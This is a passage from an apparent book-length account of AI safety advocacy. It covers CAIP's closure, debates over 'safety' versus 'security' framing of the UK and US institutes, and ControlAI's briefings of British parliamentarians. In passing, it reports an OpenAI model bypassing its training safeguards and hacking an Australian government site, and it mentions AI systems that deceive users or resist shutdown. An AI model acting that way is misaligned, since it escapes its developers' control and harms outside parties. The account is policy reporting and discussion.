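CAIP's drafters sometimes still argued like forum writers. Their definition of a medium-concern system included the explanation that such a system might speed up dangerous developments if it proved "somewhat less well-controlled than expected". They also gave reasons in their severability clause, which tells courts what to do if they strike down part of the law. It began by warning that "even a short interruption" in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm, and asked judges to amend an unconstitutional section instead of removing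 it. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, said the drafters were almost literally claiming that AI was too scary to follow the constitution. His criticism was unfair, because the clause told judges to stay within the constitution, but drafters who put reasons in an operative clause give opponents something to quote.

### The money runs out

CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year for ten staff. Its two lobbyists had to cover every member of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, but in 2025 its funding fell by more than half. By May CAIP had about $150,000, enough for one more month.

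Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and several others had turned CAIP down or not replied. According to Green-Lowe, none offered a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding. He thought its reputation among funders had "quietly plummeted". The group closed later that year.

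A former CAIP researcher wrote a less one-sided account after the closure. He had first blamed funders' dislike of advocacy, but people who knew the funders persuaded him that CAIP's own mistakes mattered more than he had thought. It had hired too fast, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked an agreed direction. Two founding members had also left early. He also thought funders set too high a bar for advocacy. His most direct answer to whether CAIP had made a difference was that nobody really knew.

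Commenters offered other explanations. A government relations professional suggested that the Politico articles tying advocates to their donors may have made it risky for well-known philanthropists to support federal lobbying. Another commenter suspected, but was not sure, that funders with stakes in AI companies avoided groups that might slow those companies down. But Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had helped fund CAIP.

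Green-Lowe also claimed in May that CAIP had changed press coverage from a story about billionaires' pet projects to one in which advocates were "the heroes". Six months later, David Sacks blamed the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

### Three researchers for every advocate

The fundraising post was the first of seven that Green-Lowe published on the forums as Mass_Driver, under the title *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He argued that the movement produced far more ideas than it could deliver to people with the power to use them. He estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to one.

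He made the count in a few hours from organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He counted people titled "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people titled "communications director" or "government relations associate" as advocates. He split managers' time between the two and made snap judgements about who worked on AI governance. He excluded technical alignment researchers, government employees, most professors and everyone based in Britain.

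He also left out CAIP's ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting them all as advocates would reduce the ratio to 3.1. Counting the 22 people at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, as researchers would raise it to 4, but he left them out too. In either case, researchers would still outnumber advocates, although nobody can fully check this because he did not publish the list. He wanted to avoid a quarrel over the names, since some organisations present themselves as mainstream think tanks and prefer not to be linked with AI safety.

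Green-Lowe thought the proportions were backwards because research helps only through the people who use it. A building crew of 1,000 can keep a surveyor busy, but in a crew of two, both should be hammering. He ranked work by how far it was from changing AI companies' incentives. Passing a law is level zero, lobbying for it is level one, drafting it is level two, and commenting on other people's proposals is level three. Papers that organise concepts or predict trends are level four or higher.

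He placed Dan Hendrycks's overview of catastrophic risks, which Wasil had used in his meetings, at level four. Only about six of its 55 pages suggest what to do, and he judged it too long for most policymakers and too vague to contain a new policy. A 73-page RAND paper on extinction mainly recommended more research, and he found nothing in it that the secretary of state could act on. He called these excellent academic papers but complained that no official had a reason to read them.

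He contrasted them with what congressional offices did not know. In December 2024, at least five offices, including some on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Two months later, he met a member of the House who did not know that people cannot simply read a language model's reasoning from its workings. In April 2025, the director of a member's local office asked for material on what a data centre is. Explaining these things required no new research.

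He argued for moving away from forum-style writing in seven long forum posts, the first of which is roughly 10,000 words. The third compares governance research to learning web design in order to run a marathon. He had some justification for the format, because he was trying to reach funders and researchers, who read long forum posts, and he put an executive summary at the top of the third. But if he was right about how policy changes, he might have better spent those hours in dozens of meetings with staff.

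### What researchers and funders answered

One commenter defended having many more proposals than draft bills, because a few policies probably do most of the good and some that look promising turn out to be harmful or unworkable. The commenter thought people should discard most ideas before anyone writes a bill. Green-Lowe thought that even the movement's roughest policies were better than none, and that whether a bill passes depends more on the news and the strength of its backers than on its quality. The reception of his own bill gives the commenter some support, since the 20 per cent provision was a drafting choice that even a sympathetic reader wanted to remove.

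Another commenter thought that many more people agreed on the dangers than on the remedies. Advocates who each push their own bill may hinder one another. The commenter's organisation preferred to define which risks are unacceptable, a question on which rival states might agree.

Funders worried that, while a wasted research grant loses only money, a clumsy lobbyist could turn AI into a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that Congress would then leave in place for decades. The former CAIP researcher agreed that this justified a higher bar for advocacy, but replied that AI was becoming political with or without the movement. He estimated that advocacy received under 3 per cent of AI safety spending, with wide uncertainty because many grants are private. Open Philanthropy rejected CAIP but did not refuse all advocacy, since it had recommended a large grant to another lobbying group, Americans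 for Responsible Innovation. One of its employees also told forum readers that in its latest hiring round it had mentioned US policy advocacy as a specialism it wanted.

The ratio does not measure what an extra advocate achieves, so it cannot show how many there should be. Some papers have also reached officials without a large lobbying effort. The British government took its definition of "frontier AI" almost directly from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and California built SB 53 around an expert report. Green-Lowe could reply that those researchers already had officials' attention and that the governor had commissioned the California report, whereas most of the papers he was criticising had no official waiting to read them.

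### Learning to write for an office

The former CAIP researcher counted more than ten fellowships that trained people for research on AI safety and none that trained them to go directly into advocacy. Programmes such as Horizon's place fellows in government, where they must learn to write for a member of Congress or an agency but are not supposed to lobby. CAIP did its own training, which taught AI safety specialists how Congress works and taught people with Washington experience why AI might be dangerous.

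Green-Lowe's series is also a guide for researchers. The fifth post covers eleven "orphaned" policies, which had sat in papers for years without anybody drafting them or taking them to Congress, and gives tips on how to adopt one. Elsewhere he advised researchers who normally write theory to comment on a particular proposal, and those who normally comment on proposals to include a draft of the law. He said that researchers who have spent four weeks on a paper should spend another eight hours getting it to somebody with the power to act. He suggested that they ask themselves which officials they had spoken to that month, and whether any had promised to co-sponsor a bill, ask a question at a hearing or write to a company.

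The former researcher compiled a package of CAIP's internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor, and complained that no advocacy group was still developing a bill on that scale. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill for state legislatures that would classify frontier models as products and let people sue their makers over defects, including poor control mechanisms. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Green-Lowe had considered more moderate than CAIP, now makes one of his arguments, writing in a discussion of federal rules for frontier AI that "principles alone seldom make for useful legislative text".

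The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would also create a federal office to oversee private inspectors. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent organisations to assess the largest developers' safety frameworks, and would have 180 days to write the rules for them. This resembles CAIP's 2025 bill, but that doesn't show that the drafters used it.

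The executive branch now has, in practice, some of the power that CAIP wanted Congress to define. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Even thezvi had worried that CAIP's agency would have too much discretion over permits, but the bill would at least have required the agency to write rules for scoring applications and let companies appeal.

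## From AI safety to national security

In February 2025, the British government removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. Two months later, the Center for AI Policy rewrote its bill for Republicans, and in June the US government dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. Some advocates had spent two years telling conservatives that AI was a matter of national security, but they disagreed about whether the new names were good news.

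### The AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. The abbreviation, AISI, stayed the same. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the name matched what most people would expect such a body to do. He said its scientists studied whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, and how it "could undermine human control". They did not look into freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias. In an ITN video report by Brooksl, he said he wanted to be honest with the public about the institute's actual work.

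Some of the work did change. Kraus (2025) noted in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the institute had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, and said the government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them in public.

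The government nevertheless claimed continuity. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Both statements are more accurate about the testing of frontier models than about the abandoned work on bias.

The government's documents differ on loss of control. The press release lists weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, but not AI that escapes human direction. In the speech, Kyle called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic", and in the letter to Onwurah he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves". The institute's first grant fund under the new name, which the government announced in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, offered up to £200,000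 for research, including work on keeping oversight and control of highly capable systems. Loss of control therefore stayed within the institute's remit. MLex's *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described the institute's role as broadening from existential risks to fraud and child abuse, while the Center for AI Policy thought the role had narrowed.

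Kyle did not cite American politics as a reason. But a few days earlier, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's statement. According to Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns*, Politico found several wording changes on the institute's website that matched themes in Vance's speech.

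### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name omits "security", but the center's listed duties mention it repeatedly. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence he promised to keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory.

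The centre stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, where it would make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangerous abilities, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries and represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the announcement as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

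Carson was right about weapons and hacking, but his claim is weaker for loss of control, which Lutnick's statement does not mention. The statement's closest phrase is "covert, malicious behavior", which the centre is supposed to look for in adversaries' systems. That duty clearly covers a Chinese model that deceives its users, but an American model that does the same falls within the centre's remit only if officials decide that the deception is a demonstrable risk to national security.

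Both ministers linked the change to free speech, and Kraus's account of Republican opinion helps explain why. Some Republicans regarded "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship around race and gender. Kraus conceded that people had sometimes used the term for work on misinformation and diversity. An advocate worried about extinction could therefore put off a Republican legislator's office by using the word "safety" before making the argument.

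### Weapons, hackers and China

Advocates in Washington adjusted quickly. When Tech Brew contacted safety groups in February 2025, Varun Krovi, who ran the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, recommended controls on chip exports and federal support for American chip factories. He said AI safety and the administration's commitment to innovation were "two sides of the same coin". Six months earlier, the same organisation was sponsoring SB 1047. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, spoke of a "strategic advantage over China" along with preventing catastrophic risks.

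The argument that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons suits officials because they already regulate pathogens and can test part of the claim. Kyle said in Munich that in 2024 models had for the first time performed at doctoral level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and that testers could get round the safeguards of every model the institute had examined. A model that answers such questions well may still be unable to guide a novice through the laboratory work, so the results give reason for concern but do not show how much a terrorist would gain.

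Cyberattacks are an even easier subject, because governments have agencies that deal with them every day. But the skill that helps an attacker find a flaw also helps a defender repair it. An official who accepts the argument may decide that his own side needs the most capable model as soon as possible.

The best-known version of the argument about competition with China came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI and, before that, for a fund backed by Sam Bankman-Fried. In June 2024 he published a book-length essay called "Situational Awareness". He thought AI systems might match human researchers by 2027 and then improve one another until they far exceeded people. He argued that the first country to build such systems would gain an overwhelming military advantage, so the algorithms and model weights at American companies were already among America's most important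 secrets, and the companies were protecting them badly. He expected the government to take charge of the work in a programme like the Manhattan Project.

Aschenbrenner still worried about alignment. He argued that if China were only weeks behind, American developers would have to rush past problems they did not understand, whereas with a lead of a year or two they could spend some of that time making their systems controllable. He therefore recommended secrecy and a larger lead, while many of his former colleagues in the movement would have recommended slowing down.

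Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends on the leading country actually using the time for safety, which he could not guarantee. In autumn 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme for "racing to and acquiring" AI that could outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. As Kraus quotes it, the recommendation is about acquiring such AI first. The commission may have reached this view independently of Aschenbrenner, but he had offered a version of the idea that people who feared AI could support.

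### Why the pitch stopped working

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy and is broadly sympathetic to the safety movement, argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that its advocates were relying on a method from 2023 that had worked only once. By his account, politicians knew they were ignorant about AI, and advocates offered them well-qualified experts who explained it and delivered their warnings along the way. Advocates appealed to conservatives by talking about national security and to liberals by talking about reining in the big technology companies. Leicht's main example of success was Rishi Sunak, who met prominent safety advocates repeatedly before he founded the British institute and called the Bletchley summit.

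Leicht argued that by 2025 politicians no longer wanted to be taught about AI. They knew more about it than before but overestimated their knowledge, which made them harder to brief. They also no longer saw the experts as neutral, since a staffer could find out with one search which side an expert had taken over SB 1047. Republicans who heard the national security case would recognise the policy behind it as one the Biden administration had wanted. Leicht thought their reflexive opposition would outweigh even a clever and justified change of argument.

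Leicht also looked at what else might make politicians prioritize AI safety. Voters told pollsters they supported regulation but did not name AI safety among the issues that mattered to them. Neither party had adopted the cause. Democrats had mostly stayed quiet when Vance attacked it, so the movement suffered for its association with them and got little in return. A third route was what Leicht called "Secret Congress", in which members of both parties quietly pass measures that nobody is fighting over, but safety advocates were asking for measures too expensive to pass that way.

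Leicht then discussed the change from "safety" to "security". He imagined Paul, head of AI security, arriving in Congress to argue for limits on open-source models and warn about loss of control. Staff notice that he looks a lot like Saul, the head of AI safety who had been visiting for years, and if they ask what the difference is, Paul can't answer that "security" sounds better to Republicans. Leicht accepted that a new name can signal a new agenda, but said the agenda has to change first, and that he saw little discussion of which proposals the movement would give up.

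He had less success with his advice to stay out of fights over state laws, which he feared would tie the movement to unpopular regulation. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws within about 18 months. But he had also doubted that state laws would affect what the companies did, and California's law did not require a report when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in 2026.

### Humans First

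Another group, Humans First, changed its messengers as well as its words. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), it grew out of a project that the Center for AI Safety set up, with early funding from Open Philanthropy. In March 2026 it gathered dozens of New Yorkers in a church hall to oppose the way technology companies were imposing AI on Americans. The speakers and organisers included Joe Allen, an associate of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Jeremy Ornstein, who became known through the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group.

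A month later Humans First announced that it was an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" fighting for an "America First AI policy". Its new leader was Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. She said combining left and right had been a great idea but was never going to work, because the two sides operate differently and "our lexicon is different".

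Kremer herself uses little language that people on the forums would recognise. She said she had joined because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults to commit crimes or kill themselves. She attacked "Big Tech billionaires" who had removed Trump from their platforms and silenced people who questioned the official account of Covid. Leicht had described the case against Big Tech as the pitch to liberals, but within about a year Kremer, a Trump ally, was making it to Trump's supporters.

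The policy had changed far less than the language. On 18 May Humans First published a letter in which more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, asked the president to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. The Center for AI Safety had supported licences for frontier AI in 2023, and the Center for AI Policy had put permits into its bills. The letter's signatories distrusted the companies, so they could support the same check without any view on misalignment.

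Critics on the right noticed where Humans First came from. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes a newsletter called The Dossier, accused the group of repackaging a regulatory programme for conservatives, much as David Sacks had accused donors of manufacturing public distrust of AI. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given money to the Center for AI Safety for several years, that Humans First had become independent before she joined, and that she was raising funds herself. She addressed the group's current funding but did not dispute its origins, and an advocate who repeated this approach would do better to publish that history at the start. Schachtel's criticism is also limited, since people can sincerely hold a position that somebody else's money first helped to organise, and Bannon's supporters had their own quarrel with Silicon Valley.

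### Lower standards

The most technical objection to the language of security comes from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accused companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism", or replacing established safety engineering methods with vaguer ones under the same names.

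Khlaaf and Myers West began with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later devised some of the first formal methods of risk analysis. Starr held that experts should measure a risk, but that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, the same as the British limit for industrial hazards. Engineers could then design a plant to meet that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West argued that no public body has set such a limit for AI, and that AI companies have relied on their own judgement instead, using an arms race with China to justify going faster.

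Their example is the safety case. In older industries this is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Engineers have to show that the system meets a numerical target set in advance. A safety function at the strictest of four standard levels may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies have used the same term for arguments that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a probability or defining the catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West feared that a defence official who recognised the term would assume these arguments were as rigorous as those in older industries.

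They also took Vance's speech as evidence of the damage. He had dismissed safety as hand-wringing and almost immediately called for "reliable power plants", although safety engineering does much to make power plants reliable.

Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, applied the argument to the British renaming. She welcomed the possibility that the institute might study the dangers of military AI, but warned against superficial checks "under the banner of security" that would clear systems before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. The press release announcing the new name also announced an agreement between the government and Anthropic.

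The point about missing limits is hard to answer. California's SB 53 specifies how much harm counts as catastrophic but not what probability of catastrophe the public should tolerate, and it lets large developers set their own thresholds. An advocate can reply that engineers set numerical limits by studying known ways of failing, and nobody yet has a list of the ways a general-purpose model can fail. Khlaaf and Myers West would answer that this is a reason to keep such a model out of a weapons system. The accusation that safety advocates want faster deployment is less fair. It fits companies that sell models to the military, and it may fit Aschenbrenner, but the Center for AI Policy wanted the government to be able to stop a release.

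### Harm without an attacker

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) raised a simpler objection on the day of the British announcement. "Safety" means preventing harm in general, as with a bridge, while "security" usually implies an enemy, as with an airport. The centre worried that the British institute would now study only harms with a clear perpetrator and neglect systems that malfunction while running electricity grids or financial markets. It compared this to ignoring an aeroplane's safety and worrying only about who the pilot is.

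Kyle's speech and letter answer part of this objection, since they kept loss of control in the British institute's remit. Ordinary malfunctions are less clearly covered. Suppose a water company uses Bittern, the invented model from earlier, to run its pumps, and Bittern misreads a faulty sensor and empties a reservoir overnight. There was no attack, and the company could still switch Bittern off. The institute might study this as a weakness in critical infrastructure, but it would have to stretch the word "security".

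The centre advised Americans that copying the British name would be fine and that arguing over names wasted time, provided the US institute kept working on technical failures as well as misuse. Lutnick chose a different name four months later, and his list of demonstrable risks contains only examples of misuse.

### The race

Critics on the left had complained about the China argument before either government renamed its AI safety institute. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* blamed think tanks close to effective altruism for presenting AI as a new arms race. Its main evidence was the Biden administration's October 2022 export controls on advanced chips. Officials who had worked at CSET, the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy funded, had earlier written about using such controls to slow China's progress. This shows that the officials held the view before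 they acted on it, but not that they got it from effective altruism, since export controls also appeal to many people with no connection to the movement.

People inside the movement made a similar complaint. Leicht noted that the safety platform had included worries about AI races and about turning AI into a security matter, and asked whether advocates who now talked about security still had those worries. Akash Wasil had also come to think that talking only about security encouraged officials to race. One reader of Leicht's essay compared the advocates to the scientists who campaigned for a ban on nuclear tests in the 1950s. Those scientists had to accept nuclear deterrence to influence policy, and then equally qualified scientists, including the physicist Edward Teller, disputed their expert claims.

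Defenders of the security argument can say that the race would have happened anyway. Kraus lists causes that have little to do with safety advocates, including the commercial rush after ChatGPT, French support for the start-up Mistral and the shock when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model in January 2025. He also notes that Britain and China held their first official dialogue on AI in the same period, so security language does not rule out talks with a rival. These are good reasons to doubt that advocates caused the race, but they do not help an advocate who has told a senator that China must not get there first and now wants the senator to support a pause.

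### Break-ins by the product

The cyber incidents of 2026 made the distinction between safety and security much harder to apply. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* described an OpenAI model that bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. By the Center for AI Policy's definitions, this was a safety failure at OpenAI, because the model did something its makers did not intend, but for the Australian officials it was a security breach. An attack by a criminal would have left much the same logs and required the same repairs.

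The incidents supported the centre's warning about harm without a hostile person behind it, and weakened Khlaaf and Myers West's claim that autonomous misbehaviour is speculative. They also gave some support to another reader of Leicht's essay, who had proposed that governments treat AI itself as "a potential adversary". On that view, "security" already covers misalignment, so advocates do not need to recast it in security terms. But governments deter or defeat adversaries, and officials who focus on the model as an enemy may pay too little attention to the company that trained it and ran the test, even though they can order that company to repair its product.

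In response, governments mixed the language of safety and security. In September 2026 leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), it asks them to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of frontier models, alongside safeguards against cyber, biological and chemical threats. Lutnick's 2025 statement had not mentioned alignment. In October the British government promised its institute another £120 million as part of a package, citing "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". Australia had kept the older name, so DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* paired the UK AI Security Institute with the Australian AI Safety Institute. The British institute's international network now has "measurement, evaluation and science" in its title,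 and neither "safety" nor "security".

The American centre had meanwhile been given its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and had stopped publishing its research. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* cited two anonymous former officials who said its staff had been told to report informally to the White House. The centre had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

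Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told AP that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter requiring executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others thought moving the staff closer to the president might bring them more influence and money. Both could happen. But a security agency has reasons to keep information about failures secret, whereas aviation regulators publish what went wrong after a crash so that other manufacturers can avoid it.

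Secrecy also affected allies. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cited reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. In September the British institute said that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He declined to promise that access would last, because Britain was relying on another country's technology.

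## ControlAI's briefings of British parliamentarians

ControlAI is a small non-profit that campaigns for governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In late 2024, with no contacts in Parliament, it began approaching members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. It asked them to sign a statement with "extinction" in its first sentence, around the time Peter Kyle removed the word "safety" from his institute's name. By February 2026, more than 100 politicians had signed.

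Supporters of the statement first note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They then praise specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, they ask the UK to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems.

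A cautious politician could accept every part of ControlAI's statement. Its first sentence reports the 2023 extinction statement, so a signatory only has to agree that the experts said it. The praise for medical AI keeps signatories from seeming hostile to technology. Labour had promised binding regulation before it won the 2024 election, so its MPs could sign without defying the party, and Conservatives could sign to embarrass the government.

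ControlAI therefore used a frightening word to make a moderate request. The Center for AI Policy's first model bill had described the danger more mildly, as "major security risks," but proposed permits backed by prison sentences.

### Who attended

Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, has written two accounts of the briefings. The first, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), covers meetings between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. In that time she briefed over 70 politicians, of whom just over a third were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the devolved legislatures. She also held eight meetings with staff alone.

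The second account, García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers September 2024 to February 2026. By then she had given 140 first briefings, only 14 of them for staff alone. MPs made up 42 per cent of the total, peers 35 per cent and devolved politicians 22 per cent. Most briefings had two people from ControlAI.

Akash Wasil had mostly met congressional staffers in Washington, while García Martínez mostly met parliamentarians. Few of them had staff with time to study AI, and some peers had no staff, so many found a 45-minute briefing useful. García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of them knew only a little about AI, mostly from using chatbots for tasks such as drafting speeches. Several said they often heard from technology companies about AI's benefits and welcomed hearing about the risks.

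She wrote to people who had shown no interest in AI, which worked better than she had expected. She also kept writing to those who did not answer. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her. At the end of each meeting she tried to ask whether a colleague might be interested.

### Quoting the signatories

García Martínez thought an advocate who said "AI poses an extinction risk" would probably be asked how, and would then have to prove the claim alone. She did not think a policy adviser at a campaign group had the authority to do that, so she instead told politicians what the signatories had said in 2023 and gave them the list of names.

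She explained who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were and pointed out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Then she let the politicians read the list, and some noticed Bill Gates's name. If the list made them uneasy, she said it had affected her the same way and that she had asked herself what was driving the concern. That led naturally into her explanation of how companies develop AI.

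Wasil had also used the 2023 statement, but he said much less about how extinction might happen. ControlAI used the list to introduce an explanation of how it might. When discussing loss of control, García Martínez could cite the International AI Safety Report and the warning in Kyle's Munich speech.

Some politicians suspected that the company heads were exaggerating AI's power in order to attract investment. García Martínez considered this a fair concern. She replied that Hinton had left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees of AI companies had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

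Her reply addresses the motive but leaves two gaps in the argument from authority. A list of signatories does not show how many experts share Andrew Ng's view that the danger is negligible. The company heads on the list were also building the most advanced systems when they signed, so their names support the claim that the risk deserves attention, but not a ban on superintelligence, which became ControlAI's main demand.

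### Starting from what an MP knows

García Martínez quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on inferential distance, in which he observed that people explaining an idea take one step back when they need to take at least two. She applied this to meetings, advising advocates to ask whether somebody new to AI would understand a term or idea before using it, and if not, to start the explanation further back.

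She listed "AGI", "machine learning", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" as words likely to confuse. A plain description usually takes only a few more words. Most MPs would understand "tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules" without having heard of jailbreaking. "Frontier systems" is a more surprising entry, because the British government had made "frontier AI" an official term in 2023. MPs may not understand the term even if it helps regulators decide which companies to cover.

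García Martínez also advised explaining how companies make AI systems before saying that a system can scheme (pursue a goal while hiding it from its developers). Politicians who have not heard that explanation may assume that only a conscious or evil machine could scheme. She explained that a system may simply work out that its developers' plan will not serve its own goals best.

She therefore began with the difference between AI and ordinary software. Engineers write ordinary software line by line and know roughly why it works, but they train an AI model on large amounts of data and can tell little about what it has learned from looking inside it. Many parliamentarians were surprised to hear that when a system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to. She could then show them a two-minute video by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, or an article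 in The Times about the same tests.

One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Other objections rested on beliefs that had nothing to do with AI. One parliamentarian said that if a company's system became too dangerous, its directors would stop it, because "That is what boards are for!" García Martínez recommended asking such people whether boards always prevent harm. Others thought controlling AI was hopeless because governments had not even managed to remove suicide videos from the internet. She answered that this was a reason to act before companies released the technology.

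García Martínez could do little about unimpressive chatbots. She joked that a robot doing a backflip gave people a better sense of what was coming than any polished pitch.

### Phrases an MP can repeat

A politician who signs a statement may have to defend it to a journalist or a constituent. García Martínez pointed out that MPs cannot say they signed because some nice people made a good case. She therefore kept technical detail to a minimum and looked for lines that a listener could use later. One was "AI is grown, not built", which sums up the comparison with ordinary software. Another was that companies are developing agents, which act with little human instruction, as well as tools.

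Her argument for regulation was also easy to repeat. Engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, and drug companies must test a medicine in stages before selling it, so AI companies should also have to demonstrate safety first. A critic would have to deny that AI resembles these industries or argue that their rules are too strict. The comparison supports testing better than it supports a ban, because regulators approve bridges and medicines. ControlAI's case for a ban also depends on the claim that nobody can currently build superintelligence safely.

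García Martínez also brought opinion polls and press cuttings, and the politicians often asked to keep the cuttings. In a YouGov poll that ControlAI had arranged, 79 per cent of respondents wanted a British AI regulator and 87 per cent wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release, though people can hold both views without worrying about extinction.

She wrote that a politician's party mattered less to how a meeting went than she had expected. A background in computing, an interest in problems such as climate change, or a child working in technology often made more difference. She advised against changing the message for different parties, because politicians would notice the inconsistency and stop trusting the advocate. "Don't make arguments others can't repeat," she wrote. Advocates in Washington, by contrast, had been adapting their arguments for Republicans and Democrats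 for years.

Halfway through one explanation, a parliamentarian stopped the ControlAI briefer and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" After that, she mentioned practical steps earlier in the conversation. Parliamentarians could add their names to ControlAI's statement, introduce a colleague or sponsor an event, all without running a government department.

### "Nobody will add their name"

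García Martínez recalls that when ControlAI first showed the statement to several staffers and MPs, they all warned, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." She found this discouraging and at times believed them. She kept the word because she thought it described the risk as leading experts saw it, and she did not want to change the experts' message.

By May 2025, a third of the politicians she had briefed had signed. The first few signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters took the most political risk and had no colleagues to point to. After about ten, support grew steadily as ControlAI gave more briefings. At around 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce their colleagues to ControlAI, and some politicians signed without a briefing.

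She concluded that advocates should check how many people gave a piece of advice before acting on it, and demand far more evidence when it concerns something they care about deeply. Two or five discouraging comments are a small sample. But a committed campaigner could use the same rule to dismiss good advice. The sceptics were wrong about whether anyone would sign, but the signatures don't test the rest of their advice.

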